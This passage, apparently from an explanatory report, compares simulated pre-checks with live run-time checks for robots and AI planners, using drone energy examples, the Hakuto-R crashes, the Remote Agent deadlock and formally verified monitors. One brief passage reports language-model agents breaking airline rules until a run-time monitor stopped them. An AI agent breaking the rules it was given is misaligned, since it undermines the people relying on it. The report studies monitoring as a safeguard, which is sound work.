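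Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other traffic. They guarantee that the car won't cause an accident as long as other road users follow the rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who swerves into a stationary car.

Much of the calculation can happen in advance. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) presents a method that precomputes the set of places a robot might reach while following each of a family of trajectories, all of which include a fail-safe manoeuvre. While driving, the robot only has to compare these sets with its predictions of the surroundings. The method guarantees that the robot responds correctly to its predictions, but another part of the system must ensure that they are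 accurate.

### How much freedom the check leaves the planner

A fallback check tests whether the robot could safely abandon its plan, so it can reject a plan that would have been safe to finish. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with two other methods that have this weakness. Model predictive shielding tests only one candidate, which follows the planner for a single control interval and then switches to the fallback. Backup CBF is a barrier-function filter that keeps the robot in states from which the fallback would work.

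In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to move into a pocket in the wall. In another, a car drove along a clear lane next to a moving vehicle, and its fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. The results are averages over five trials.

| Method | Corridor: planner's command used | Corridor: reached goal | Corridor: computing time | Road: planner's command used | Road: computing time |
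|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper, one candidate at a time | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, candidates in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the corridor, the other two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. At some points on the way to the goal, it would be unsafe to turn back at the next instant but safe to continue and stop at the goal. gatekeeper finds that option because it tries later switching times. On the road, the other methods made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear.

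The computing times are small compared with the time between updates, which was 100 milliseconds in the corridor and 50 on the road. But gatekeeper's check in the corridor covered up to 10 seconds of the planner's route and 12 seconds of the fallback, so it required predicting the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. That is easy for a simulated obstacle moving at a steady 3 m/s but unrealistic for a pedestrian. With a shorter look-ahead, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Agrawal and colleagues did test the original method on a real quadrotor, which detected obstacles as it flew among them.

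This approach wastes very little energy when applied to batteries. *meSch* (2024) schedules several quadrotors that share a charger. They returned with about 3% of their charge left when the charger was fixed, and about 8% when it was mobile. On the example drone, 3% would be 1.8 Wh, far below its 10 Wh reserve, so here too the engineer has to allow for the reserve separately. *meSch* also requires a gap between visits, because a fallback that ends at an occupied charger isn't safe. In a later simulation of four quadrotors, *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) sets the gap so that no more than two are travelling to or from the charger at once.

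### Checking whether the planner will arrive

A robot that always has a safe fallback may still never reach its goal. *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* (Kehler, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, applies run-time checks to this liveness problem. Geometric planners compute the next movement almost instantly, using a formula in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Proofs that the robot will arrive depend on conditions such as obstacles having simple shapes. In a cluttered kitchen these conditions fail, and the robot may stop where attraction and repulsion balance.

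Kehler's algorithm, Scenario-Shield, runs alongside the planner. It samples positions near the robot, simulates the planner from each one and records which simulations reach the goal within a set time. If necessary, it then alters the planner's formula to keep the robot in the region where the planner succeeds. To save time, it classifies samples from partial simulations and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to limit how often these classifications are wrong. Another method extends the result from the samples to the continuous region around them, also with a known probability of error.

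In simulation, a wheeled robot and a robot with an arm on a mobile base reached their goals more reliably with the algorithm than without it. The statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof and depends on the simulations matching the real robot, but it applies to obstacles of any shape.

### Building the constraint in from the start

Engineers can also avoid replanning by working out in advance what the robot should do in every situation. McGhan and Murray do this for a model rover in *Application of Correct-by-Construction Principles for a Resilient Risk-Aware Architecture*, using TuLiP, a tool that generates a controller from requirements in temporal logic. The rover travels between five locations, and some pairs are joined by both a short, risky route and a longer, safer one that uses more energy. Energy and risk are whole-number variables with limits.

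The requirement has the form

$$\text{assumptions about the environment} \;\rightarrow\; \text{guarantees about the robot}$$

TuLiP treats planning as a game between the robot and its environment. It looks for a strategy that meets the requirements whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. If it finds one, the robot can follow it without planning again. If none exists, the engineers know before the mission that their requirements cannot be guaranteed. The specification only requires the robot to meet them while the assumptions hold, so the strategy guarantees nothing once the environment breaks one.

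The main objection is the number of states. Suppose the drone works in a 2 km square, on a grid with points 100 m apart, and the model has 61 battery levels in steps of 1 Wh and ten wind levels. That gives $21 \times 21 \times 61 \times 10$, or about 269,000 states. If the controller must also record which of ten masts the drone has inspected, the total rises to about 275 million.

Coarser steps reduce the number of states but make the controller too cautious. Flying 100 m against the wind uses 1.5 Wh, which the model has to round up to 2. The model then estimates that the flight home needs 40 Wh instead of 30, so the controller would not let the robot fly to the mast. Half-watt-hour steps would fix this but nearly double the number of states. Planning during the mission avoids the problem because the planner has to consider only the situation the robot is actually in.

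CIRCA, which David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin developed at the University of Michigan in the early 1990s, combines the two approaches and makes timing part of the plan. Its planner works from a model of what could go wrong and the shortest time in which each danger could cause a failure. For each danger, it chooses a test and a response. A scheduler then works out whether the robot's processor can run all the tests often enough. Only a plan that passes goes to a separate real-time system, which carries it out while the planner works on the next one.

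Suppose an obstacle can appear as little as 1 second before a collision. Testing for it takes 0.1 seconds and braking takes 0.6, so the robot must start a test at least every 0.3 seconds, which takes up a third of the processor's time. Four dangers like this would need more time than the processor has. The scheduler would reject the plan, and the planner would have to find another, perhaps one in which the robot drives more slowly and has longer to react. So before the robot starts the plan, CIRCA determines whether its responses will run on time, which was not done for SOTER's drone. CIRCA's check works only if the planner's figure for the shortest warning is right.

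## Simulated pre-checks against live checks: what each catches and costs

The drone's planned inspection of the mast passes a simulation that assumes still air but fails a live check on arrival. Both checks apply the same energy rule correctly, but to different information.

| | Simulated pre-check | Live check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Maps, forecasts and assumptions | Current measurements |
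| How far ahead | To the end of the plan | The present moment, unless it includes a prediction |
| Computing time | Seconds to hours | Usually milliseconds |
| After a refusal | Change, postpone or cancel the plan | Use whatever safe fallback is left |
| Human review | Before the robot moves | Of the rule beforehand and the trace afterwards |

Checking a plan through to its end matters most when each step is harmless on its own. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes a robot arm whose built-in software carries out each reach correctly, although the reaches together lead to a collision. The proposed check finds the grid cells that the whole path crosses and rejects the plan before the arm moves if any of them is unsafe.

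A person reviewing a simulated drive can object to something that no rule covers, as Perseverance's drivers did when they adjusted Claude's route near the sand ripples. This kind of review is hard to reproduce in a live check, because a person can't react in time to a decision the robot makes in milliseconds.

Some methods combine features of simulated pre-checks and live checks. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes predictive monitors, which use a model to forecast violations while the robot is working. *WAtcher* (2026) makes its prediction just before each short group of actions. These checks start from fresh measurements, but how far ahead they can look depends on how long their model stays accurate and how long the robot can wait for an answer.

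### Five days of flights to the mast

Suppose the drone has to inspect the mast once a day. On four days out of five the air is still, and the drone uses 8 Wh per kilometre in both directions. On the fifth day, wind lowers consumption to 7 Wh per kilometre on the way out and raises it to 15 on the way back. The table compares four ways of deciding whether to fly and inspect.

| Totals over five days | Inspections | Wasted flights | Reserve violations | Energy used (Wh) |
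|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still-air pre-check | 5 | 0 | 1 | 212 |
| Worst-case pre-check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still-air pre-check, then live check at the mast | 4 | 1 | 0 | 204 |
| Perfect forecast before takeoff | 4 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

With the still-air pre-check, the drone completes the most inspections, but on the windy day it lands with 8 Wh instead of 10. The worst-case pre-check assumes wind every day. It requires 62 Wh, more than the battery holds, so the drone never flies.

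Adding a live check at the mast prevents the violation and still allows the four calm-day inspections. On the windy day, the drone turns back at the mast and uses 44 Wh on the wasted trip, more than the 40 Wh needed for a complete inspection on a calm day. A perfect forecast would avoid that trip, but the drone still couldn't complete the fifth inspection because the plan needs more energy than it can carry.

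Suppose that the forecast, like real ones, is imperfect: it predicts 80% of the windy days but also predicts wind on 10% of the calm ones. Over 100 days, 20 of them windy, the drone stays at home on 16 windy days and 8 calm ones. If it also runs a live check at the mast, it completes 72 inspections and wastes 4 flights. With the live check alone, it would complete 80 inspections and waste 20 flights. Whether adding the forecast is an improvement depends on how much an inspection is worth. Even with the forecast, the drone needs the live check, because without it the 4 windy flights would break the reserve.

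A wind reading at the base just before takeoff would also help, if the wind at the mast is similar and doesn't change much during the flight.

### When the check at the mast comes too late

Now suppose the wind is stronger and the flight home uses 19 Wh per kilometre. The drone again reaches the mast with 46 Wh, but it needs 38 to fly home and 10 for the reserve, or 48 in total. The live check blocks the inspection, but the drone still lands with only 8 Wh, so the check no longer protects the reserve. Blocking the inspection is still worthwhile, because a drone that inspected the mast first would arrive home with an empty battery.

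The point of no return is where the remaining charge exactly covers the flight home and the reserve. If $x$ is the distance from the base in kilometres, then

$$60 - 7x = 19x + 10 \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{50}{26} \approx 1.92$$

The drone passed this point about 77 m before the mast. At 10 m/s, that is less than eight seconds before it arrived.

If the drone uses $c$ Wh per kilometre on the return flight, the point of no return is $50/(7+c)$ km from the base. This point lies before the mast if $c$ is more than 18. If $c$ is 14 or less, the drone can safely complete the inspection. The check at the mast therefore keeps the drone from breaking its reserve only when $c$ is between 14 and 18.

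The drone has to repeat the check during the flight, not just before each action, because the planner treats the whole outward flight as one action and the point of no return lies inside it. Each extra kilometre uses 7 Wh and adds 19 Wh to the energy needed to get home, so the margin shrinks by 26 Wh per kilometre, or 0.26 Wh per second at 10 m/s. If the drone checks every five seconds, the margin can fall by 1.3 Wh between checks, so the drone should turn back once the margin is below 1.3 Wh. SOTER's decision module accounts for what could happen beyond its next check for the same reason.

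### Actions that the robot cannot interrupt

Repeating a check helps only if the robot can still act on the result. Suppose a drone arrives at a mast when the flight home uses 14 Wh per kilometre. It has 46 Wh, exactly enough for a two-minute inspection and the flight home with its reserve intact, so it begins. After one minute the wind strengthens, and the flight home now uses 15 Wh per kilometre. The drone has 42 Wh left and needs 40 to get home with its reserve. If it is hovering with a camera, it can inspect for another 30 seconds and leave in time. If it has clamped a sensor to the mast and can't release it early, it leaves with 38 Wh and lands with 8, which is 2 Wh below its reserve.

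Before starting an action it can't interrupt, the robot must allow for the worst conditions that could arise until the action ends. The live check then becomes a small simulation that starts from current measurements. Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for this simulation by making the action interruptible, for example by fitting a quick-release clamp.

Communication delay can keep people from interrupting an action that the robot itself could stop. When Mars is at its average distance from Earth, which JPL gives as 225 million km, a stop command sent in response to an image from Perseverance would arrive at least 25 minutes after the rover took the image. In 25 minutes, at the average speed of its second AI-planned drive, the rover would move about 41 m. Live checks therefore have to run on the rover itself.

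A command that was right when the planner chose it can become dangerous after a delay of only milliseconds. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory planner that decides to restart a conveyor. Before the command reaches the controller, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam.

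In the experiments, giving commands an expiry time didn't help. When a pause came before the software released a command, the outdated command still got through every time. Checking the state of the line just before release stopped all of these commands. But that check read a copy of the controller's state, so there was always a gap in which it could miss a pause, between a few milliseconds and just over 100 milliseconds after the planner submitted the command.

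Only a check inside the controller removed the gap between testing the state and acting on it, because the controller did both in the same cycle. One version tested whether the line was running. Another used a version number that the controller increased whenever the line's state changed. Each command carried the number from the last check, and the controller rejected the command if the number had changed since. This also caught cases in which the operator had paused and restarted the line after the last check, when a planner might need to replan.

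Version numbers can cause many false alarms if they cover too much. Suppose relevant and irrelevant updates arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and the software waits for a time $\Delta$ between its two checks. The probability that it refuses a valid command is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

With 100 updates per second and a 5-millisecond wait, this is 39%. In one test, a version number covering the whole system made the software refuse every valid command. Limiting the number to the facts the command depended on removed the refusals caused by unrelated updates.

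D'Agati and colleagues exempt stop commands from these checks, so missing or outdated information can't keep a machine running. Their results come from software controllers rather than certified industrial equipment, but the gap would arise in any system that checks a copy of the state. How much the gap matters depends on the task. The outbound drone loses only 0.026 Wh of its margin in a tenth of a second, but restarting a conveyor a tenth of a second after someone has paused it could cause an injury.

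### The lunar lander that rejected a correct reading

On 26 April 2023, the first Hakuto-R lander crashed on the Moon. Its Japanese operator, ispace (2023), traced the failure to a combination of terrain, software and incomplete simulation.

ispace had moved the landing site from a plain called Lacus Somniorum to the inside of Atlas Crater after completing its main design review in February 2021. Its technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told SpaceNews that it made the change "to maximize the benefit of the mission". Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace had tested landings at the earlier site extensively but chose the final one only a month before the December 2022 launch. ispace says that its simulations didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route.

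The descent then went wrong as follows:

1. The lander crossed the crater's rim, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and its measured altitude rose sharply.
2. The measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than the engineers had allowed for.
3. A filter, which they had included to protect the lander from a faulty sensor, classed the reading as an error. From then on, the software ignored the sensor.
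4. The software's estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface.
5. The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s until it ran out of propellant, then fell.

At 1 m/s, the remaining 5 km would have taken 83 minutes. Courthouse News reported an estimated impact speed of more than 100 m/s.

A simulation with the right terrain would probably have revealed this fault. The cliff was there before launch, and the failure came from how the software reacted to it, so engineers could have reproduced the problem on the ground. The successful simulations used the earlier site and so tested a different plan.

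The lander also had the live information it needed, but a live check, the filter, wrongly flagged a correct reading as faulty and fell back on the estimate, which was wrong. A better check might have re-evaluated the sensor when its readings stayed consistent, or detected that the lander had reached "zero altitude" without touching anything. But the second test would have come late. To land from there, the lander would have needed to descend much faster and then brake, and it may not have had enough propellant left.

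For the next mission, ispace modified the software and chose the approach to the landing site more carefully, Ujiie explained in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The lander on that mission crashed on 6 June 2025 for a different reason. ispace (2025) found that its laser rangefinder delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough, most likely because the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

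The lander was last recorded 193 m up and travelling at 42 m/s, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*. If it was heading almost straight down, it had less than five seconds left. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 4.6 m/s², plus enough thrust to counter lunar gravity.

More simulations of the terrain wouldn't have fixed a weak rangefinder, but a simulation in which the readings arrived late could have shown the engineers how low the lander could safely descend without them. A live check could then have ordered an abort if no valid reading had arrived by that height, provided that the lander had enough thrust and propellant to climb away. ispace expects the new choice of sensors and the extra testing to add as much as 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions.

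### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI program called the Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a working space probe. The program planned the probe's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that it ran smoothly from Monday morning until about seven the next morning. The team then noticed that it hadn't switched off the ion engine as planned. Part of the program had deadlocked.

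The cause was a gap between a check and an action inside the software. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how two tasks could end up waiting for each other:

1. The first task checks a counter to see whether a new event has occurred. None has, so it decides to sleep until one does.
2. Before it falls asleep, the second task signals an event.
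3. The first task misses the signal and goes to sleep.
4. The second task waits for a signal that only the first can send.

The programmers should have made the check and the start of the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

Ground testing had missed this fault. The same two tasks had raced thousands of times without a deadlock, and the fault didn't appear in more than 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight system testbed. Each test run tries only one of the many orders in which the tasks can act. The usual bound of $3/N$ on the failure probability after $N$ clean runs didn't apply to the flight, because timing on the probe could differ from timing on the ground.

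The most realistic tests were slow. The team could run only ten in four weeks on one high-fidelity testbed, so it did most of its testing on simpler simulators, one of which ran seven times faster than real time. Nayak and colleagues say that these tests revealed more than 800 bugs in six months, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 over 18 months. By either count, simulation was very useful, but it was poorly suited to finding a fault that depended on rare timing.

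Some assumptions in the tests were also wrong. The planner's tests assumed the probe could turn in 20 minutes or less, but real turns could take more than an hour. During the flight, the planner also followed an unexpected line of search because a file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the one on the ground, though it still produced a correct plan.

A live check with a deadline would have detected the deadlock soon after the engine should have stopped. It couldn't have made the Remote Agent finish its plan, but there was plenty of time to recover. The probe was healthy, and either the ground team or the probe's onboard fault protection could shut the Remote Agent down with a single command. The team used the Remote Agent's low-level commands to gather information, then ended the run. Hakuto-R had no comparable fallback in its final descent.

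Model checking, which searches through the possible orders of events instead of sampling them, did find the fault. In 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used it on another part of the Remote Agent and found an error with the same pattern. After that study ended, the programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight. After the deadlock, the researchers asked for the source code without being told where the error was. They narrowed the search to about 700 suspicious lines and demonstrated the deadlock within a weekend.

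Model checking took a lot of work when the researchers had to start from scratch. In 1997, they spent about 12 person-weeks building the model and one week checking it. In 1999, they extracted a model in about two hours because they already suspected a particular piece of code.

The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. The Remote Agent ran again that Friday with the fault still in it. The managers considered a second deadlock very unlikely, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it happened. Before the flight, every correction had also required new tests, so a review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. The team often preferred to keep a known bug and adjust the mission to avoid triggering it.

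During the Friday run, a live check worked as intended. Supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and the Remote Agent stopped the startup sequence instead of assuming success. It then completed the remaining objectives.

### Using simulation to set the limits for live checks

Engineers can also use simulations to calculate limits in advance, and the robot then compares live measurements with those limits. SOTER's map of danger zones and the fault limits that Perseverance's drivers adjust before each drive both work this way.

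Engineers could simulate the drone's flight home from 20 distances in each of ten wind speeds, with 300 runs for each combination. If a run took one second, all 60,000 would take about 17 hours on one computer. The drone would carry only a table of 200 numbers, showing the energy needed to get home for each combination, and could look up the right number almost instantly.

If each number is the highest consumption in its 300 runs, one more flight under the same conditions has a 1 in 301 chance of using more, because each of the 301 flights is equally likely to use the most. Like the $3/N$ bound, this depends on independent runs and a realistic simulator.

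If the simulator is wrong, the live check will apply the wrong limit to a correct measurement, much as Hakuto-R's filter did. A filter that tolerated a 4 km jump in altitude would have accepted the correct reading at the cliff, but also a faulty reading that was 4 km out. Simulating the actual route shows how large a genuine jump can be, so engineers need to recalculate the limit when the route changes. They should also record the range of conditions they simulated. If the drone meets a wind stronger than any in its table, it should treat the energy needed as unknown and turn back while it can.

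*SENTINEL* (2025) tests AI-controlled robots in simulation against constraints written in temporal logic, and suggests using the same formulas to monitor real robots. In a small study with a robot arm, constraints that had worked in simulation also matched real hazards in the arm's plans. The paper leaves a larger study, with sensor noise and imperfect movement, to future work.

Information can also flow from the field back to simulation. Caldas and colleagues describe recording unusual behaviour in the field and recreating it in simulation to understand it. For the drone, every flight home would provide a measurement to compare with the table.

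### Experiments that come close to a comparison

No published experiment appears to test the same robot on the same tasks with only a simulated pre-check, only a live check, both, and neither. Several recent studies make parts of this comparison.

The clearest numbers come from software agents that handle airline customers' requests, not from robots. *Soteria* (2026) added safeguards one after another to agents based on two language models. The agents broke the rules 13 and 27 times with unverified plans, and still did so 10 and 24 times with plans verified in advance. Splitting the plans into smaller parts and adding a run-time monitor reduced both counts to zero.

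Success rates, which count only tasks completed without a violation, also rose, from 46% to 60% for one model and from 32% to 62% for the other. The drone's live check, by contrast, makes it miss an inspection. The results probably differ because a software agent can often try something else after a refusal, while the drone has already used 14 Wh. *Soteria* doesn't show how well the monitor would work without the verified plans, because it tests the two only together.

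*LOGIV* (2026) removed checks one at a time from a system that controls robots in simulated handling tasks. Removing any of its three checks during execution lowered the success rate. Without the logical check on repaired plans, success on tasks with disturbances fell from 60% to 57%. With 100 attempts per setting, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Success also meant only that the robot finished its task, which isn't the same as staying safe.

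*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with both kinds of check. Before the robot starts, the system screens the user's request and steps through the plan symbolically to look for violations. During execution, a monitor tests some conditions before each action and others after it, and halts the robot if one fails. On a benchmark of 230 requests, the screening stage accepted none of the unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. The paper reports only that the run-time monitor was useful in trials with a real robot, and doesn't give the number of violations it prevented.

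## What a verified guarantee depends on

A proof about a run-time check covers only part of what keeps the robot safe. SOTER's decision module switched correctly every time, yet its simulated drone crashed 34 times because the safe controller ran too late. The check at the mast, which allows the inspection only if the battery holds at least 48 Wh, depends on five things, any one of which can fail while the others work.

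| What the check needs | How it could fail at the mast |
|---|---|
| Correct monitor code | A programming error makes the monitor accept 46 Wh |
| Timely execution | The check runs after the drone has clamped a sensor to the mast |
| Accurate sensing | The battery holds 46 Wh but the gauge reads 49 |
| An available fallback | The wind is faster than the drone, which can't fly home |
| The right constraint | The rule covers the flight home, but nobody included the energy for landing |

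### Proving the code correct

Proofs have covered the code more fully than the other things a guarantee depends on. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker, so the theorems are about the same definitions that run.

An engineer gives the monitor four limits: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a top speed and a maximum contact force. At each check, the monitor rates the risk from the distance between the person and the robot. Excessive speed raises the rating to at least "warning", and excessive force raises it to at least "danger". An emergency signal always sets it to "emergency". The monitor then selects an action.

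| Risk | Actions the policy allows | Action the monitor picks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Continue, slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Let $c$ be the engineer's limits, $s$ the current measurements, and $A(r)$ the actions allowed at risk level $r$. Rashid proved two main properties for every $c$ and $s$. The first is policy compliance:

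$$\text{action}(c,s) \in A(\text{risk}(c,s))$$

The second is minimal intervention, which means that no allowed action is milder than the one the monitor picks:

$$\text{severity}(\text{action}(c,s)) \le \text{severity}(a) \quad \text{for every } a \in A(\text{risk}(c,s))$$

In a case study, the monitor responded to seven situations from an assembly task. It let the robot continue when nobody was there and when a person was at a safe distance. It slowed the robot when the person came within the warning distance or the robot moved too fast, and stopped it when the person came too close or the contact force was too high. It triggered an emergency stop when it received the emergency signal, even though everything else was normal. Lean checked a proof of each result.

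Both theorems are small. Once the monitor has rated the risk, proving them only requires checking four rows of a table, which a careful reader can do by eye. The practical gain is that nobody has to copy a verified design into another language by hand, which the delivery robot's designers had to do.

The theorems assume that the risk rating is right, which is harder to establish. If a sensor misses a person standing next to the arm, the monitor receives "nobody present" and lets the robot continue, in full compliance with the policy. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, so it responds the same way to a person running towards the arm as to one walking away at the same distance. It hasn't yet run on live sensor data, and Rashid lists prediction, numerical estimates of risk, a connection to ROS 2 and tests on physical robots as future work.

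LeanSafeHRC has one fixed policy, whereas VeriMon accepts rules that engineers write in a temporal logic. Schneider, Basin and colleagues used the Isabelle proof assistant in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* to prove that VeriMon's algorithm reports violations correctly for every rule in a large part of that logic. The rules can refer to particular objects as well as times. For example, a rule might require a matching confirmation one or two seconds after every request. Suppose requests D and E arrive at second 1, D's confirmation at second 2 and E's at second 5. VeriMon reports E as a violation at second 5, when it receives the first event with a time later than second 3. Until then, a valid confirmation could still come.

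VeriMon's proof took only about 3,000 lines, but the program is slower than MonPoly, the unverified tool it builds on. On one test rule, VeriMon handled about 4,000 events a second, compared with MonPoly's 23,000. Both are fast enough for a battery that reports 25 times a second. VeriMon still uses MonPoly's unverified code to read the rules and the event log, so a mistake in that code could make it check the wrong rule.

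A verified monitor is also useful for testing others. Schneider and colleagues fed random inputs to VeriMon and two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, and found cases where both unverified tools departed from the logic's standard meaning. *VeriMon*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, describes the tool's development since then. A later version has faster algorithms, also proved correct, and exposed more bugs in MonPoly.

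### Checking each monitor after compiling it

Copilot, the NASA tool that generates monitors as C code, has a different kind of proof. Verifying an entire compiler can take a team several years. The developers instead spent just under a year building CopilotVerifier, which checks each program that the compiler produces. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* explains how it works:

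1. It shows that the specification and the C program start with the same stored values.
2. It assumes that the values match at some arbitrary step, and shows that they still match at the next.
3. It shows that both raise the same alarms during that step.

By induction, the two then agree for as long as the monitor runs. The paper's example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. An automated solver proves 5 facts about the starting values and 44 about the step, of which 30 show that the program stays within its own memory.

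CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 instead of 0 when the number was zero. In a drone's monitor, a bug like that could make level flight count as climbing.

The proof still depends on the correctness of the compiler that turns C into lower-level code, CopilotVerifier's model of that code, and its account of what a Copilot specification means. CopilotVerifier also checks an unoptimised version of the program, while engineers may install an optimised one on the robot. For calculations with fractions, it normally shows only that the C program does the same operations in the same order as the specification. Unlike VeriPhy, it doesn't check whether rounding could push a reading over the threshold.

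### Running the check on time

CopilotVerifier proved that the C code for the monitors flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center matched the specification. The evidence that the monitors used a limited amount of time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements.

Even a fast check runs late if slower software runs before it. Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, explain how this happens in the standard single-threaded set-up. ROS 2 programs consist of short functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. A scheduler collects the functions that are ready, runs each one to the end, and only then looks for new ones. If a function becomes ready several times during a round, it still runs only once in the next.

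Suppose a safety check should run every 100 milliseconds, and the scheduler has just collected three other functions to run: an image-processing function that takes 400 milliseconds and two that take 50 each. If the check becomes due a moment later, it waits half a second. It comes due five times during that wait but then runs only once. Meanwhile, the drone, flying at 10 m/s, travels 5 m and uses about 0.13 Wh. That much energy hardly matters to the energy check on the way to the mast, but the same delay in an obstacle check could cause a crash.

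Engineers can give timers their own thread, although Casini and colleagues say this isn't always feasible in complex systems. Researchers have also developed methods to calculate the longest delay in a ROS 2 program, but the scheduling rules have changed between versions. Timers didn't have to wait for the next round in versions up to Dashing, but they did from Foxy, released in 2020. The more recent Jazzy has moved towards running functions in the order they become ready. An upgrade can therefore invalidate a timing analysis even if the monitor hasn't changed.

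*Safe-ROS* (2025) points out that ROS was not designed for formal verification or certification. The paper's solution is a separate, formally verified program that supervises the rest of the robot.

### How sensor error enters the check

The drone's battery gauge, like the fuel gauge in the ModelPlex example, is never exact. If its largest possible error is $\delta$, the drone can be sure of having 48 Wh only if the reading $\hat e$ meets the condition

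$$\hat e \ge 48 + \delta$$

With a gauge accurate to within 3 Wh, the threshold rises from 48 Wh to 51 Wh. At the mast, the battery holds 46 Wh, but the gauge could read as much as 49 Wh. A check against 48 Wh would then wrongly allow the inspection, which a check against 51 Wh would refuse.

Possible errors in other quantities also raise the threshold. If the estimate for the flight home could be 1 Wh per kilometre too low, the 2 km flight may need another 2 Wh, and the threshold rises to 53 Wh.

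The correction depends on $\delta$, which comes from tests of the gauge that may not cover an old battery or a very cold day. A gauge stuck at 60 Wh can also be wrong by any amount. Engineers can check the reading against the energy the motors should have used, but they need to choose the tolerance carefully, because Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct altitude reading in a similar check.

### Learning the error from past flights

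Often nobody knows a firm upper limit for an error. In that case, *conformal prediction*, the statistical method Kehler used to check a motion planner, gives a margin large enough to cover the error with a chosen probability.

Suppose the drone has made 99 flights home. After each one, the engineers subtracted the predicted energy from the energy it actually used. They sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest and add the 95th, say 2 Wh, to every future prediction. As with the simulated flights home, the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order if the mix of conditions stays the same, so it has at most a 5% chance of being larger than the 95th. In general, with $n$ past errors and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

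$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The method works even if the prediction comes from a neural network or a poor formula, because a worse prediction only makes the margin larger. A strict guarantee needs a lot of data, though. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 past flights, and guaranteeing at most one in a thousand requires at least 999.

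The 5% failure rate is also an average over all flights. Suppose one flight in five is made in wind, and the margin is always large enough on calm flights but too small on a quarter of windy ones. The overall failure rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but in wind, when the drone most needs the margin, the rate is 25%. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for windy conditions, using only flights made in wind.

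The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change. If the 99 flights took place in summer, and gusts in autumn push the error above 2 Wh on 20% of flights, the monitor will fail four times as often as its designers intended, and the calculation won't show the increase. As in the bound for simulated runs, the difference between the old and new conditions can add to the failure rate, and more summer flights don't reduce that difference.

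The engineers can keep counting underestimates. With a 5% failure rate, they should expect about 5 in 100 flights, and if they see 20, conditions have almost certainly changed. Some newer versions of the method enlarge the margin automatically after each underestimate. However, the margin grows only after a failure, and each failure may mean that the drone lands without its full reserve.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

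Every margin makes the check refuse some actions that would have been safe. Suppose the gauge's error is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 Wh to +3 Wh. The table shows what happens at different thresholds when the battery holds slightly too little for the inspection, and when it holds 2 Wh more than the inspection needs.

| Reading required (Wh) | Unsafe inspection allowed, with 47.5 Wh | Safe inspection refused, with 50 Wh |
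|---|---|---|
| 48 | 42% | 17% |
| 49 | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% |
| 51 | 0% | 67% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate gauge reduces both. With a gauge accurate to 1 Wh, a threshold of 49 Wh would prevent every unsafe inspection and never refuse the drone with 50 Wh.

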